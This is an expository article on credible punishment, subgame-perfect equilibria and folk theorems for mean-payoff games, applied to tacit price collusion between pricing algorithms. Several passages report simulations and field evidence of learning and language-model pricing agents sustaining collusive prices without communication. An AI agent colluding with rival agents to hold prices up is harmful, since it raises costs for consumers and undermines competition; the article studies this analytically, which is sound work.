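# Credible punishment and tacit collusion between AI agents that maximise long-run average reward

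## Tacit collusion, threats and long-run average reward

Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices, or other terms of trade, better for themselves than they would be under competition, without agreeing or communicating. A cartel gets similar prices by meeting and agreeing, which competition law usually forbids. Tacit collusion can arise where the same firms compete repeatedly, because each firm can then make tomorrow's price depend on what the others charge today.

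Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, work through the standard illustration. Two firms sell the same good at the same unit cost. In a single encounter neither can hold the price above cost, since whichever firm charges slightly less takes all the customers. Now let them meet in every period, and suppose that both charge some higher price and split the resulting profit π. A firm that shaves its price takes the whole of π for one period. If the rival answers by pricing at cost from then on, the undercutting firm earns nothing afterwards. Whether the undercut is worth it depends on how much later profit counts, which economists express by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1: a euro in the next period is worth δ euros now, a euro two periods ahead δ², and so on. Keeping to the high price is at least as good as undercutting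 when

$$\frac{\pi}{2}\left(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots\right)\ \ge\ \pi .$$

The sum in brackets equals 1/(1−δ), so the condition simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. With n firms, each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by deviating, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Three firms need a discount factor of at least 2/3.

Tacit collusion depends on the price war that firms expect if one of them undercuts the others. The price war must cost the undercutting firm more than it gained, and, as Ivaldi and colleagues stress, it must also be in the interest of the firms that would wage it. These two conditions can conflict. Firms can always return to ordinary competition, but that may not be enough to deter undercutting. A fiercer price war costs the undercutting firm more, but it also costs the punishing firm money, so the punishing firm needs a long-run reason to carry it out.

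Software now sets many of these prices. According to an OECD (2025) note for the G7, pricing algorithms account for competitors' likely responses and change prices in real or near real time. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews field evidence of widespread automatic repricing on Amazon. It also reports that margins at German petrol stations rose after both firms in a local duopoly had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, puts the rise at almost a third. Higher margins do not prove that threats are holding prices up, because a program may also price high if it has never learned that undercutting pays.

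To measure how far a market has moved towards collusion, economists use two benchmarks. The competitive price is the price that results when each firm best-responds to the other in a single round. The monopoly price is the one that maximises the firms' joint profit. In the illustration above the competitive price equals cost, but most simulations use products that differ a little, so that a dearer firm keeps some of its customers and the competitive price lies above cost. In the simulated market of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, unit cost is 1, the competitive price about 1.473 and the monopoly price about 1.925. The collusion index places the average price between the two benchmarks:

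$$\text{collusion index}=\frac{\text{average price}-\text{competitive price}}{\text{monopoly price}-\text{competitive price}} .$$

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Pairs of learning agents in this market settled at an average index of 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) applies the same index to agents built on language models. Frick reports the profit gain, which uses the same scale with profits in place of prices. The two figures usually differ for the same market because profit does not rise linearly with price.

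### Strategies, equilibria and credible threats

Game theory gives threats an exact meaning. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what a player will do after every possible course of events, including those the plan itself would never bring about. A deviation is any other strategy the player could follow instead. A threat is a part of a player's strategy that specifies what it will do after another player deviates. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by deviating while the others keep to their strategies.

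A well-known weakness of this definition is that it places no restriction on threats that nobody ever has to carry out. Brice (2026) gives a small example in *The Weak Negotiation Function*. One player can stay at the starting position or pass the move to a second player, who can then stay put or go on to a position where both earn 1 at every step from then on. Everywhere else both earn 0. In one Nash equilibrium, the first player passes the move, the second goes on, and both get an average reward of 1. In another, the second player plans to stay put and the first, expecting this, never passes the move. Both then earn 0, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone, since the first player would gain nothing by passing and the second never gets a turn. The second player's plan is foolish, because if the move did arrive, staying put would give up a payoff of 1 for no benefit.

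A subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) excludes such plans. It is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium after every history, where a history is any finite course of play, including one that could only arise through a player's mistake. Brice's second equilibrium is not an SPE because it is not a Nash equilibrium after the history in which the first player has just passed the move. A threat is credible when it belongs to an SPE, because a player who had to carry it out could not do better by deviating, given what everyone plans from then on.

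Credibility in this sense is narrower than in ordinary speech. A firm or program that really would start a ruinous price war may deter its rivals very effectively, but its threat is not credible if another response would serve it better once a rival has undercut it.

### Games on graphs and the mean payoff

A convenient setting is a game on a finite directed graph. Each vertex belongs to one of the players, and a token sits on one vertex. The owner of that vertex chooses an outgoing edge and moves the token along it, and the edge gives each player a reward, which may be negative. Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the game never ends. A history is a finite path through the graph, and a play is an infinite path. All players see the whole history, and a player's strategy assigns a next edge to each history that ends at one of that player's vertices.

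A play pays each player an endless stream of rewards, and to compare plays one has to turn the stream into a single number. The mean payoff does so by averaging. Writing r(k) for a player's reward at step k, counted from 0, Brice, Raskin and Van den Bogaard (2023), in *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games*, define it as

$$\text{mean payoff}=\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} r(k) .$$

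The fraction is the average of the first n rewards, and lim inf denotes the lower limit, which is the lowest value that this running average keeps coming arbitrarily close to. If the average settles down, the lower limit is the value at which it settles, but it need not settle. Suppose that a player earns 3 per step for 2 steps, then 1 per step for 4 steps, then 3 for 16 steps, then 1 for 256, and so on, with each block as long as the square of the one before. Later blocks are far longer than all the earlier ones combined, so the running average keeps swinging between values near 3 and values near 1. The mean payoff of this stream is therefore 1.

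Taking the lower limit is a cautious convention. Velner (2012), in *The Complexity of Infinitely Repeated Alternating Move Games*, points out that the best equilibria would be much easier to find with the upper limit. The players could cooperate to favour each of them in turn for longer and longer stretches, and each player's score would reflect only that player's own good stretches.

The usual alternative to the mean payoff is the discounted sum r(0) + δr(1) + δ²r(2) + …, as in the example of the two firms. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) defines both on the same graph with the same rewards, so they differ only in how they evaluate a path. Discounting gives the first steps the most weight, whereas the mean payoff gives no weight to any finite stretch of play.

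This is because changing the first m rewards of a play, where all rewards lie between 0 and 4, changes the sum in the formula by at most 4m. The average over n steps therefore changes by at most 4m/n, which tends to zero as n grows. A player who earns 0 for the first thousand steps and 3 thereafter has an average of 2.997 after a million steps and a mean payoff of exactly 3. In Frick's pricing example, a firm undercuts once, gains 20% in that period and escapes punishment, and both firms then return to their old prices for good. The gain averages 10% over 2 periods, 0.2% over 100 periods, and zero in the limit. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted average gain never falls below 1%, however long the horizon.

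A colluding firm that cares only about its mean payoff gains nothing from undercutting any finite number of times if everyone then goes back to the old prices. Likewise, a price war that ends after finitely many steps doesn't lower the mean payoff of the firm that wages it. An early move can affect the mean payoff only by changing how the others play for the rest of time.

### The alternating price game

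A small pricing game illustrates these definitions. Two firms, A and B, take turns setting a high or low price, which stands until the same firm's next turn. After every move, both firms collect a reward based on the two current prices: 3 each if both are high, 1 each if both are low, and if they differ, the low-priced firm gets 4 and the high-priced firm gets 0. Velner motivates games of this type with the example of telecommunications companies that watch each other's prices and can change their own at any time.

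The game has four vertices, one for each combination of whose turn it is and the rival's current price. The mover's own price does not matter, since the move is about to replace it.

| Vertex | Mover sets high | Mover sets low |
|---|---|---|
| A to move, B's price high | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 0 |
| A to move, B's price low | A gets 0, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |
| B to move, A's price high | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
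| B to move, A's price low | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

After one firm sets a price, that price stands while the other firm takes its turn. For example, if A sets a low price, the token moves to the vertex "B to move, A's price low".

In a single step, the moving firm earns more by pricing low, whatever its rival's price is. It earns 4 rather than 3 if the rival's price is high, and 1 rather than 0 if it is low. Low is therefore the competitive price. High is the monopoly price, because the firms earn 6 in total when both price high, 4 when their prices differ and 2 when both price low. Each firm's mean payoff is 3 if both price high for ever and 1 if both price low for ever. A firm can secure a mean payoff of 1 by always pricing low, since it then earns 1 or 4 at every step from its first move on. It cannot secure more, because against a rival that always prices low it earns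 1 by pricing low and 0 by pricing high.

If both firms price high no matter what, they are not in equilibrium, because either could raise its mean payoff from 3 to 4 by switching permanently to the low price. Always pricing low is an SPE, since it is an equilibrium after every history. Another strategy is to price high until either firm has priced low, and to price low for ever after that. If both firms follow it, they earn 3 each. A firm that undercuts earns 4 for one step but at most 1 per step from the rival's next turn on, so its mean payoff falls to 1 at best. The threat is credible because, once the price war has begun, pricing low is a best reply to a rival that will price low for ever. High prices are thus an SPE outcome without any communication. General theorems also support many other cooperative outcomes for players who care only about their average payoff.

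With discounting, the same threat works only if firms are patient enough. Keeping the high price is worth 3/(1−δ), while undercutting is worth 4 now and 1 at every later step, or 4 + δ/(1−δ). The threat therefore deters undercutting if δ is at least 1/3. The mean payoff removes this condition because it corresponds to unlimited patience.

### Where the average is a fair model and where it misleads

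Unlimited patience is a less strange assumption than it sounds for agents that change prices every few minutes, because a discount factor applies per period and a year contains many periods. Frick calculates that a factor of 0.99 per half hour, which looks patient, amounts to a yearly factor on the order of 10⁻⁷⁷. Such an agent would place almost no value on next year's profit. A firm that discounts next year's profit by a more ordinary 5% has a half-hourly factor of about 0.999997, far above any of the thresholds just given.

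Discounting also causes technical problems when the agents learn. Discount factors so close to 1 make the estimated values very large, which causes numerical trouble in Q-learning, where the agent keeps a table of the long-run value of each price in each situation. Agents that use neural networks instead of a table have another problem, which Frick describes using earlier work by Naik and colleagues. A network can represent only some of the possible strategies, and one of these may have a higher discounted value than another in some situations and a lower one in others, leaving no single best strategy. If long-run behaviour does not depend on the starting point, each strategy has a single average reward, so the strategies can be ranked clearly. Frick's own pricing agents maximise average reward for this reason.

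The model is weakest when the stretch of play it ignores is long in human terms. Frick's agents needed around 50,000 periods to learn to keep prices high. With hourly prices that is nearly six years, and the mean payoff gives those years no weight, whether the firms made or lost money in them. A price war of a million steps doesn't lower a firm's mean payoff either, though no real firm would be indifferent to it, and many products would be off the market before it ended. A real firm would also care about a 20% windfall from one unpunished undercut. Results about the mean payoff are informative about lasting patterns of pricing, but they are of little use for predicting what firms will do in a particular month.

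Within those limits, judging whether such agents can collude raises three questions. Which cooperative plays can credible threats support when every player maximises only its long-run average reward? Can a computer decide, given the graph and the rewards, whether an equilibrium with collusive payoffs exists? And do agents that learn by trial and error, some of which have reached high prices in simulation, make credible threats?

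## Folk theorems for players who count only the average

When players meet repeatedly and can see every move, credible threats can support almost any form of cooperation. Game theorists call this the folk theorem because they knew a result of this kind before anyone published it. *Long-Term Competition* (Aumann and Shapley, 1994), written in the 1970s, proved it for subgame-perfect equilibria (SPEs) and average payoffs. Ariel Rubinstein found the same theorem independently at about the same time.

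The theorem concerns repeated games, in which the players play the same game in every round, choosing their actions simultaneously and then seeing what everyone chose. A list of average payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if some joint play produces it. Each player also has an adversarial value (usually called the minmax payoff), which is the best average it can secure when all the others try only to hurt it. According to the theorem, a list of average payoffs is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) exactly when it is feasible and gives every player at least its adversarial value.

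No equilibrium, Nash or subgame perfect, can give a player less than its adversarial value, because the player could switch to a strategy that secures that value. Every feasible payoff that gives each player at least this value is an equilibrium payoff, even when threats must be credible. Sorin (1992) states in *Repeated Games with Complete Information* that requiring subgame perfection does not reduce the set of equilibrium payoffs.

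### Why punishing costs nothing on average

Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, prove the theorem by constructing the strategies. The players agree on a cycle of γ rounds that gives each player i an average of w_i, and they repeat it for ever. If one player deviates, the others finish the current cycle, then hold that player down to its adversarial value v_i for m rounds, and then start the cycle again. Let g be the most that anyone can gain in one round by deviating. The punishment is long enough if

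$$\gamma g + m\,v_i\ \le\ m\,w_i .$$

The deviating player gains at most g in each of the γ rounds before the punishment starts. It then earns at most v_i per round for m rounds, when the cycle would have given it an average of w_i. If w_i is larger than v_i, some m is large enough for the losses during punishment to offset the gain, and a player who deviates repeatedly then never averages more than w_i.

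The punishers also need a reason to follow through, since punishing a deviator may lower their own payoffs. But the loss lasts only m rounds, after which everyone returns to the cycle, so it does not change anybody's mean payoff. A punisher gets its cycle average whether it punishes or shirks, so it gains nothing by shirking. These losses also cannot accumulate without limit, because the equilibrium check lets only one player deviate while everyone else follows the plan. A player considering shirking therefore has at most one punishment of somebody else left to carry out.

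If w_i equals v_i, no fixed m works, because the player can still get w_i while being punished. Sorin's version of the proof handles this case by varying the length of the punishment. After a deviation in round n, the others punish until the deviating player's average so far is within 1/n of w_i. If the player keeps deviating, each deviation comes later, so each punishment brings the average closer to w_i. The mean payoff is the lower limit of these averages, so it cannot exceed w_i.

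The punishers are only just willing to punish. An SPE requires only that no player gain by deviating, so a punisher can be indifferent. Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate this with a game in which the agreed play gives player 1 a reward of 2 per round and player 2 a reward of 3. Player 2 can get 5 for one round by deviating. Player 1 can hold player 2 down to 1, but only with an action that earns player 1 nothing, when another action would earn it at least 1. Player 1 can't credibly threaten to do this for ever, but it can credibly threaten to do it for two rounds and then return to the agreed play if players count only the average. The rewards 0, 0, 2, 2, … have the same mean payoff as 1, 1, 2, 2, …, although a player who gave the first two rounds any weight would refuse to punish.

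### What the two firms can sustain

In the alternating price game the firms move in turn, but the argument still works because two turns are always enough to bring both prices back to high. Brice and colleagues take a rule for finding the feasible payoffs from earlier work by Chatterjee and others. It applies when the players can get from every vertex to every other. One averages the rewards around each simple cycle, a loop that visits no vertex twice. Players can spend any share of their time on each loop, so every weighted average of these averages is feasible. Plays whose running averages never settle add some further payoffs, but none that matter here.

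The price game has six simple cycles. In four of them both prices stay fixed, which gives the averages (3,3), (1,1), (4,0) and (0,4), with A's payoff written first. The other two pass through all four combinations of prices and give each firm an average of 2. The feasible payoffs therefore fill the quadrilateral with corners (1,1), (4,0), (3,3) and (0,4). Each firm can guarantee itself an average of 1 but no more, so the theorem excludes payoffs that give either firm less than 1. Along the edge from (3,3) to (4,0), B loses 3 for each unit that A gains, so B's payoff reaches 1 when A's is 11/3. The sustainable averages fill the quadrilateral with corners (1,1), (11/3,1), (3,3) and (1,11/3).

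The theorem does not require colluding firms to share the proceeds fairly, as the corner (11/3, 1) shows. There, B always prices high, and A prices low in two of every three turns. Each price lasts two steps, so in six steps A earns 4 four times and 3 twice, while B earns 0 four times and 3 twice. B therefore averages 1, which is also the most it could average in a permanent price war. It cannot gain by breaking away, because that would start the war.

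A permanent price war can support every point of the region, since it holds both firms to exactly 1 and is itself an equilibrium. A much shorter punishment is enough to support (3,3). Suppose that each firm, on its turn, sets a low price if its rival's price is low and its own standing price is high, and otherwise sets a high price. A firm that follows this rule answers an undercut with one low-price turn and then returns to the high price.

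If A always prices low against this rule, B's price alternates between low and high. Each of B's prices lasts two steps, so A's rewards repeat the sequence 1, 1, 4, 4, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. Other deviations do no better. An undercut earns A 4, then 1 once B responds. The next two steps bring at most 1 and 4, after which B's price is high again. So A earns at most 10 over four steps, compared with 12 from pricing high. After any history, two firms following the rule return to high prices within a few turns and average 3 each. The rule is therefore an SPE.

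This mild threat works only if firms judge payoffs by their long-run average. After the punisher has lowered its price, the rule requires the punished firm to raise its own, which earns it 0 and then 3. If it kept its price low for one more step, it would earn 1 and then 4, and both prices would still return to high. The extra 2 does not change the long-run average, but a firm that gave it any weight would break the rule.

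### Punishment when players discount the future

With discounting, every round affects a player's total payoff, so a player that gives something up to punish another must be compensated later. The simplest solution is a punishment that no player wants to abandon, such as the permanent price war in the alternating price game. Friedman's trigger strategies work this way, punishing a deviation by playing an equilibrium of the one-round game forever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that this punishment may be milder than the worst the players could do to each other, so trigger strategies support only outcomes that everyone prefers to the one-round equilibrium.

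Harsher punishments can sustain collusion between less patient firms. *Notes for Repeated Games* (Modica, 2025) gives an example in which two firms choose low, medium or high output. They earn 10 each if both choose low, 7 each if both choose medium, which is the one-round equilibrium, and −15 each if both choose high and flood the market. A firm that chooses medium against a low-output rival gets 15. The threat to produce medium output forever deters this if the discount factor δ is at least 5/8. The firms can instead threaten to flood the market for one round and then return to low output, repeating the flood if either fails to take part. This works if δ is at least 3/5.

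Deterring the original deviation needs only δ ≥ 1/5. The 3/5 threshold comes from getting both firms to flood the market, because a firm that produced little while the other flooded would earn 0 instead of losing 15. Each firm accepts the loss because they return to low output, and 10 per round, only after both have flooded.

The punishments used in the proof for average payoffs do not work when players discount future rewards. Fudenberg and Maskin show this with a game in which two players mix rounds that give each of them 1 with rounds that give each −1, so that both average a small positive amount, say 0.1. To punish, a player must accept −2 per round while the punished player gets 0. Compared with the agreed average, the punished player therefore loses 0.1 per round and the punisher loses 2.1. To make the punisher carry out the punishment, the other player must threaten one about 21 times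 as long, and enforcing that threat requires another about 21 times longer still. Players who do not discount can keep lengthening the threats. With any δ below 1, even an endless punishment causes only a limited loss, so eventually no threat is large enough to enforce the one before it.

For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin avoid the chain by having both players punish each other simultaneously for a fixed number of rounds. Any deviation during this phase restarts it, and the players are rewarded for completing it by returning to cooperation. Every feasible payoff above the adversarial values is then an SPE outcome if δ is close enough to 1.

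Three players can defeat this method. Fudenberg and Maskin let each of three players choose between two options, and all three earn 1 if they make the same choice and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently. Yet with discounting no SPE gives anyone less than 1/4. Whatever the players plan, at least two of them lean towards the same option, each choosing it with probability 1/2 or more, so the third can match them with probability at least 1/4. If a is the lowest payoff that an SPE can give, measured as a discounted average, then this player can get at least 1/4 now and a afterwards, so

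$$a\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\tfrac14+\delta a ,$$

which simplifies to a ≥ 1/4 for every δ below 1. For players who count only the average, by contrast, payoffs all the way down to 0 are sustainable.

The three players always earn the same, so nobody can reward a punisher without also rewarding the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin exclude such cases by requiring the set of feasible payoffs above the adversarial values to have as many dimensions as there are players. The players can then adjust their future play so that those who punished earn slightly more for ever than if they had shirked. For patient players, this small permanent bonus outweighs any temporary loss from punishing. Under this condition, the folk theorem holds with discounting for any number of players.

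Abreu's penal codes organise such threats using the agreed path and one punishment path for each player, which is the path of the SPE that is worst for that player. If a player deviates from any of these paths at any time, play moves to the start of that player's punishment path. Osborne and Rubinstein show that such codes can support every pure-strategy SPE outcome of a discounted game, so the punishment need only depend on who deviated last. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take trigger strategies and penal codes as the standard for what counts as a punishment scheme. The response must make deviating from a prescribed path unprofitable, and it must be worth carrying out.

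Discounting also makes a proposed equilibrium easier to check, because it is enough to show that no player gains by deviating in a single round and then returning to the plan. That test is not sufficient for mean payoffs. If both firms always price high in the alternating price game, their strategies pass the test because one undercut leaves the average at 3. But either firm would gain by undercutting for ever.

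### When the situation changes from round to round

In a repeated game, only the players' memory carries over from one round to the next. A stochastic game adds a state, such as each firm's capacity or standing price, which changes with the players' actions and possibly with chance. Games on graphs are the special case without chance in which one player moves at a time. Because a deviation can change the state as well as the rewards, players have more ways to deviate than in a repeated game.

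Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the theorem to this setting. The main assumptions are that, for very patient players, neither the set of feasible payoffs nor any player's adversarial value depends on the starting state. Dutta also needs a condition on the variety of payoffs, like Fudenberg and Maskin's. The assumption about starting states matters because players punish and reward each other through future play. Yamamoto (2014), in *Stochastic Games with Hidden States*, notes that they can do this flexibly if the same payoffs are available from every starting state. If moves cannot be undone, a deviation may make the agreed play permanently impossible, and the argument fails.

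*The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) guarantees this independence by requiring that no single player can keep play away from any state forever. The other players can then make the current state almost irrelevant to the distant future. The alternating price game violates this condition, because a firm that always prices low ensures that its rival never faces a high price. The game still satisfies Dutta's assumptions, because from every vertex the firms can reach the same averages and each can secure exactly 1.

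### Possible is not the same as likely

The folk theorem shows that collusion can be stable among self-interested players, but it gives no reason to expect collusion, because it supports competition just as well. Modica's notes include a short proof that repeating an equilibrium of the one-round game is always an SPE of the repeated game. The others' future play does not depend on what a player does today, so the player can do no better than its best response to their play today. In the price game, the payoffs from permanent low prices are a corner of the sustainable region, which also contains the payoffs from permanent high prices and every point on the line between the two. The theorem excludes only the payoffs that give one of the firms less than 1, which make up a third of the area of the quadrilateral of feasible payoffs.

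Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, shows that subgame perfection places almost no restriction on what players do over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. An investigator who finds that a year of prices is consistent with some subgame-perfect equilibrium has therefore learned very little about why the prices were high.

With discounting, the theory predicts that collusion among more sellers requires more patience. In Modica's model of firms that choose quantities, the discount factor needed to sustain collusion with trigger strategies rises from about 0.53 with two firms to 0.75 with ten. Firms in urgent need of cash may also become too impatient to keep colluding. Players who care only about the average are patient enough for any number of firms, so the theorem for average payoffs cannot explain why collusion might be harder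 with ten sellers than with two.

The theorem also requires that there be no known last round. Sorin shows that with the price game's rewards, simultaneous moves and a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium payoff is (1,1), however many rounds there are. Osborne and Rubinstein disagree in their textbook about how to interpret this. Rubinstein argues that people who play twenty rounds mostly ignore the end until it is close, so an infinite game describes their reasoning better. Osborne replies that infinite games allow so many outcomes that agreement with one of them is uninformative. Osborne's argument is stronger on prediction, but Rubinstein's is a fair defence of the infinite horizon for firms that do not know when their rivalry will end.

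### Losses that vanish in the average

A more basic objection is that a finite loss, however large, does not change the long-run average. Osborne and Rubinstein reply that some decision-makers do put overwhelming weight on the long run, and they mention nationalist struggles. This reply does not fit firms well, because they can go bankrupt in the short run.

A better reply is to change how players compare streams of rewards. Under the overtaking criterion, a player prefers one stream to another if the running total of the differences between them eventually stays above some fixed positive amount. All rounds still count equally, but a gain or loss in a single round now matters. For example, the stream −1, 2, 0, 0, … is better than a stream of zeros, although both have the same mean payoff. Punishing for a finite number of rounds can now leave the punisher worse off, so the proof needs a hierarchy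 of threats. Anyone who fails to punish is punished in turn, for long enough to make shirking a net loss, and so on. Rubinstein (1979) developed this approach in *Equilibrium in supergames with the overtaking criterion*. Osborne and Rubinstein prove a version in which an SPE can support the endless repetition of any one-round outcome that gives every player more than its adversarial value.

The choice of criterion matters more if groups of players can deviate together, as a few members of a larger cartel might. Rubinstein's *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames* examines equilibria that no group can profitably leave. Under the average criterion, the set of equilibrium payoffs again stays the same when threats must be credible, but an example shows that it can change under the overtaking criterion.

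One can also defend the average as an approximation to very patient discounting. If one stream has a higher limiting average than another, a player with δ close enough to 1 prefers it. But how close δ must be depends on the streams, and for any fixed δ the player prefers the stream with the lower average if the other's higher rewards come late enough. Fudenberg and Maskin's result implies that the average is usually a good guide to what patient players can sustain in equilibrium, but their game in which three players receive identical payoffs shows that it can be wrong for every δ below 1.

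A *Blackwell equilibrium* must remain an equilibrium at every discount factor close enough to 1. This test is stricter than the usual one, but it doesn't require knowing exactly how patient the players are. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) finds that when players see each other's actions, these equilibria support a large set of payoffs, though a smaller one than the usual folk theorem for patient players. The set is smaller because some punishments require players to randomise, and a player who is indifferent between two actions at one discount factor will generally not be indifferent at another.

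The two firms' threat of a permanent price war stays credible under the overtaking criterion, as it does for patient firms that discount. The rule with a single low-price turn is credible only when the firms maximise their average reward, and not under overtaking or at any discount factor below 1.

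## When a threat is credible if moves cannot be undone

The folk theorem for repeated games relies on players being able to return to the agreed play after a punishment. In a game played on a graph, they may be unable to return, because a single move can permanently close off part of the game, as when a firm sells a factory or drives a rival out of the market.

### A war with and without a way back

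The accommodate-or-fight game is a small example in which the theorem fails. Two firms have divided a market between them, and each earns 2 per step as long as firm 1 stays in its own part. Firm 1 can leave the arrangement at any time, and firm 2 must then make an irreversible choice to accommodate or fight. From then on, firm 1 earns 3 and firm 2 earns 1 per step if firm 2 accommodates, and both earn 0 if it fights.

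Suppose firm 2 plans to fight. Firm 1 then earns 2 by staying and 0 by leaving, so it stays, and firm 2 never has to act. Neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is not a subgame perfect equilibrium (SPE), because once firm 1 has left, firm 2 gets 1 by accommodating and 0 by fighting. In every SPE, firm 2 accommodates, firm 1 eventually leaves, and the payoffs are (3,1).

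Yet (2,2) meets both conditions of the folk theorem. The firms can produce these payoffs, and each gets at least its adversarial value. That value is 2 for firm 1, because it can always stay, and 1 for firm 2, because it can always accommodate. The theorem does not apply because the payoffs the firms can reach depend on where the token is. At the start they can reach (2,2), (3,1) or (0,0), but once the war has begun they can reach only (0,0). Dutta's version for games with changing states excludes such cases by assumption.

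A harsher war would not make the threat credible. Even if firm 1 lost 100 per step from fighting, firm 2 would still be choosing between rewards of 0 and 1 for itself.

If we add an edge that lets firm 2 end the war and restore the arrangement, the firms can repeat the loop of breach, war and restoration many times, so the rewards along it can affect their long-run averages. The step in which firm 1 leaves the arrangement gives rewards of (3,1), and every step of the war, including the one that ends it, gives (0,0). Firm 1 plans always to stay. Firm 2 plans to answer each breach with two steps of war, the second of which restores the arrangement.

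After a breach, firm 2 now earns a mean payoff of 2 if it fights and 1 if it accommodates. It also wants to end the war, since fighting for ever would earn it 0. Firm 1 cannot gain by leaving. If it leaves finitely often, its mean payoff is still 2, and if it leaves at every opportunity, its rewards repeat 3, 0, 0 and average 1. The strategies form an SPE, and the threat of war supports (2,2).

In the folk theorem's proof for average payoffs, punishers are often only just willing to punish. Firm 2 strictly prefers to, so its threat also works for firms that discount the future, if they are patient enough. Fighting earns firm 2 nothing for two steps and 2 per step afterwards, which is at least as good as 1 per step from the start if

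$$\frac{2\delta^2}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\delta},$$

that is, if δ is at least about 0.71. Deterring firm 1 takes less patience, a δ of about 0.37.

The threat is credible here because the war is reversible, not because it is harsh. Firm 2 fights to restore the arrangement, which was impossible in the original game. This holds whichever firm can end the war. If only firm 1 could, it would do so at once to earn 2 instead of 0, and firm 2 would fight because it expected this. Reversibility makes (2,2) possible but not certain, because firm 2 accommodating and firm 1 leaving is still an SPE.

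### Punishments that have to grow

Two steps of war are always enough in that game, but in other games no fixed number of steps is enough. Brice and colleagues give an example with two vertices, where Alice and Bob each own one. The player whose vertex holds the token can keep it there for another step or pass it to the other player. Keeping it gives that player a reward of 0 and the other player 1, while passing it gives both players 2.

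If both players always pass, both earn 2, the highest reward in the game. This is an SPE and requires no memory. But credible threats can also support much lower payoffs. A player who always passes earns at least 1 per step, and the other can hold that player to 1 by keeping the token for ever, so each player's adversarial value is 1. Brice and colleagues show that every feasible pair of payoffs in which both players get at least 1 is the outcome of some SPE.

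Suppose Alice keeps the token for two steps and then passes it, and Bob passes it straight back. Alice's rewards repeat the sequence 0, 0, 2, 2 and average 1, while Bob's repeat 1, 1, 2, 2 and average 1.5. Alice would do better to pass at once. To stop her, Bob must threaten to keep the token whenever she passes early. Each punishment has to end, because he cannot credibly threaten to keep the token for ever when that would earn him 0 and he can always get at least 1 by passing.

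Suppose each punishment lasts m steps. If Alice always passes at once, she earns 1 in each of those m steps and 2 in each of the two passing steps that follow, so her average is

$$\frac{m+4}{m+2}\ =\ 1+\frac{2}{m+2} .$$

This is more than 1 for every m, so Alice gains by repeatedly breaking the arrangement. Bob can prevent this only by punishing for longer each time, as in Sorin's proof of the folk theorem, so that Alice's average approaches 1. Each punishment is still finite, so it does not lower Bob's long-run average.

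A strategy of this kind needs infinite memory, so no program with a fixed number of internal states can carry it out. A deterministic program with N states that is holding the token must either pass it within N steps or repeat a state and keep it for ever. Its finite punishments therefore last at most N steps.

This is not much of an obstacle for a real program, because Bob only has to store the number of steps so far and Alice's total reward. At one move per second, a 64-bit counter can count the steps for more than 500 billion years. A Q-learning agent with a fixed table cannot keep such a count, since its table has finitely many rows, but the resulting error is small. If Bob's punishments stop growing at 1,000 steps, Alice can gain at most about 0.002 per step. Punishments of a fixed length are enough if the arrangement gives both players more than 1. For example, they must last at least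 18 steps to hold Alice to 1.1.

### A game with no credible plan at all

Some mean-payoff games have no SPE whatever. The standard example comes from Solan and Vieille (2003), in *Deterministic Multi-Player Dynkin Games*. Alice and Bob take turns, and whoever has the move can end the game or pass. Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues (2014), in *Non-existence of subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium in perfect information games with infinite horizon*, give these payoffs:

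| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice ends the game | −1 | 2 |
| Bob ends the game | −2 | 1 |
| Nobody ever ends it | 0 | 0 |

This becomes a mean-payoff game if passing has a payoff of zero and each way of ending the game leads to a vertex where the players receive the listed payoffs at every step forever. Alice would like the game never to end, but if it must end, she would rather end it herself. Bob wants it to end, preferably by Alice's move.

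In one of the game's Nash equilibria, Alice ends the game on her first turn because Bob plans to end it on his. If she passed, she would get −2 instead of −1. But Bob's threat isn't credible, because once Alice has passed, he would rather pass too and let her end the game on her next turn.

No other plan is credible either, at least if the players do not randomise. To see why, suppose they had an SPE.

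1. After every history, somebody eventually ends the game. Otherwise Bob would get 0, and he could get 1 by ending it on his next turn.
2. Bob never plans to end the game. Suppose that he did after some history, and consider what would happen if he passed instead. By step 1, somebody would end the game later. If that were Alice, Bob would get 2 instead of 1, so he would gain by passing. If it were Bob, Alice would be waiting for −2 when she could end the game at once for −1, so she would gain by deviating.
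3. Alice therefore ends the game after every history and gets −1. But Bob never ends it, so she could pass for ever and get 0.

The third step contradicts the assumption that the strategies were an SPE. Solan (2002) explains the difficulty in *Subgame-Perfection in Quitting Games with Perfect Information and Differential Equations*, using a variant in which chance decides who moves. Bob can get Alice to end the game only by threatening to end it himself, which would leave both of them worse off than if she ended it. Without the threat, she lets the game run for ever, which is even worse for Bob.

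*Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games* (2014) derives the same result from each player's ranking of the three outcomes, so it does not depend on the exact numbers.

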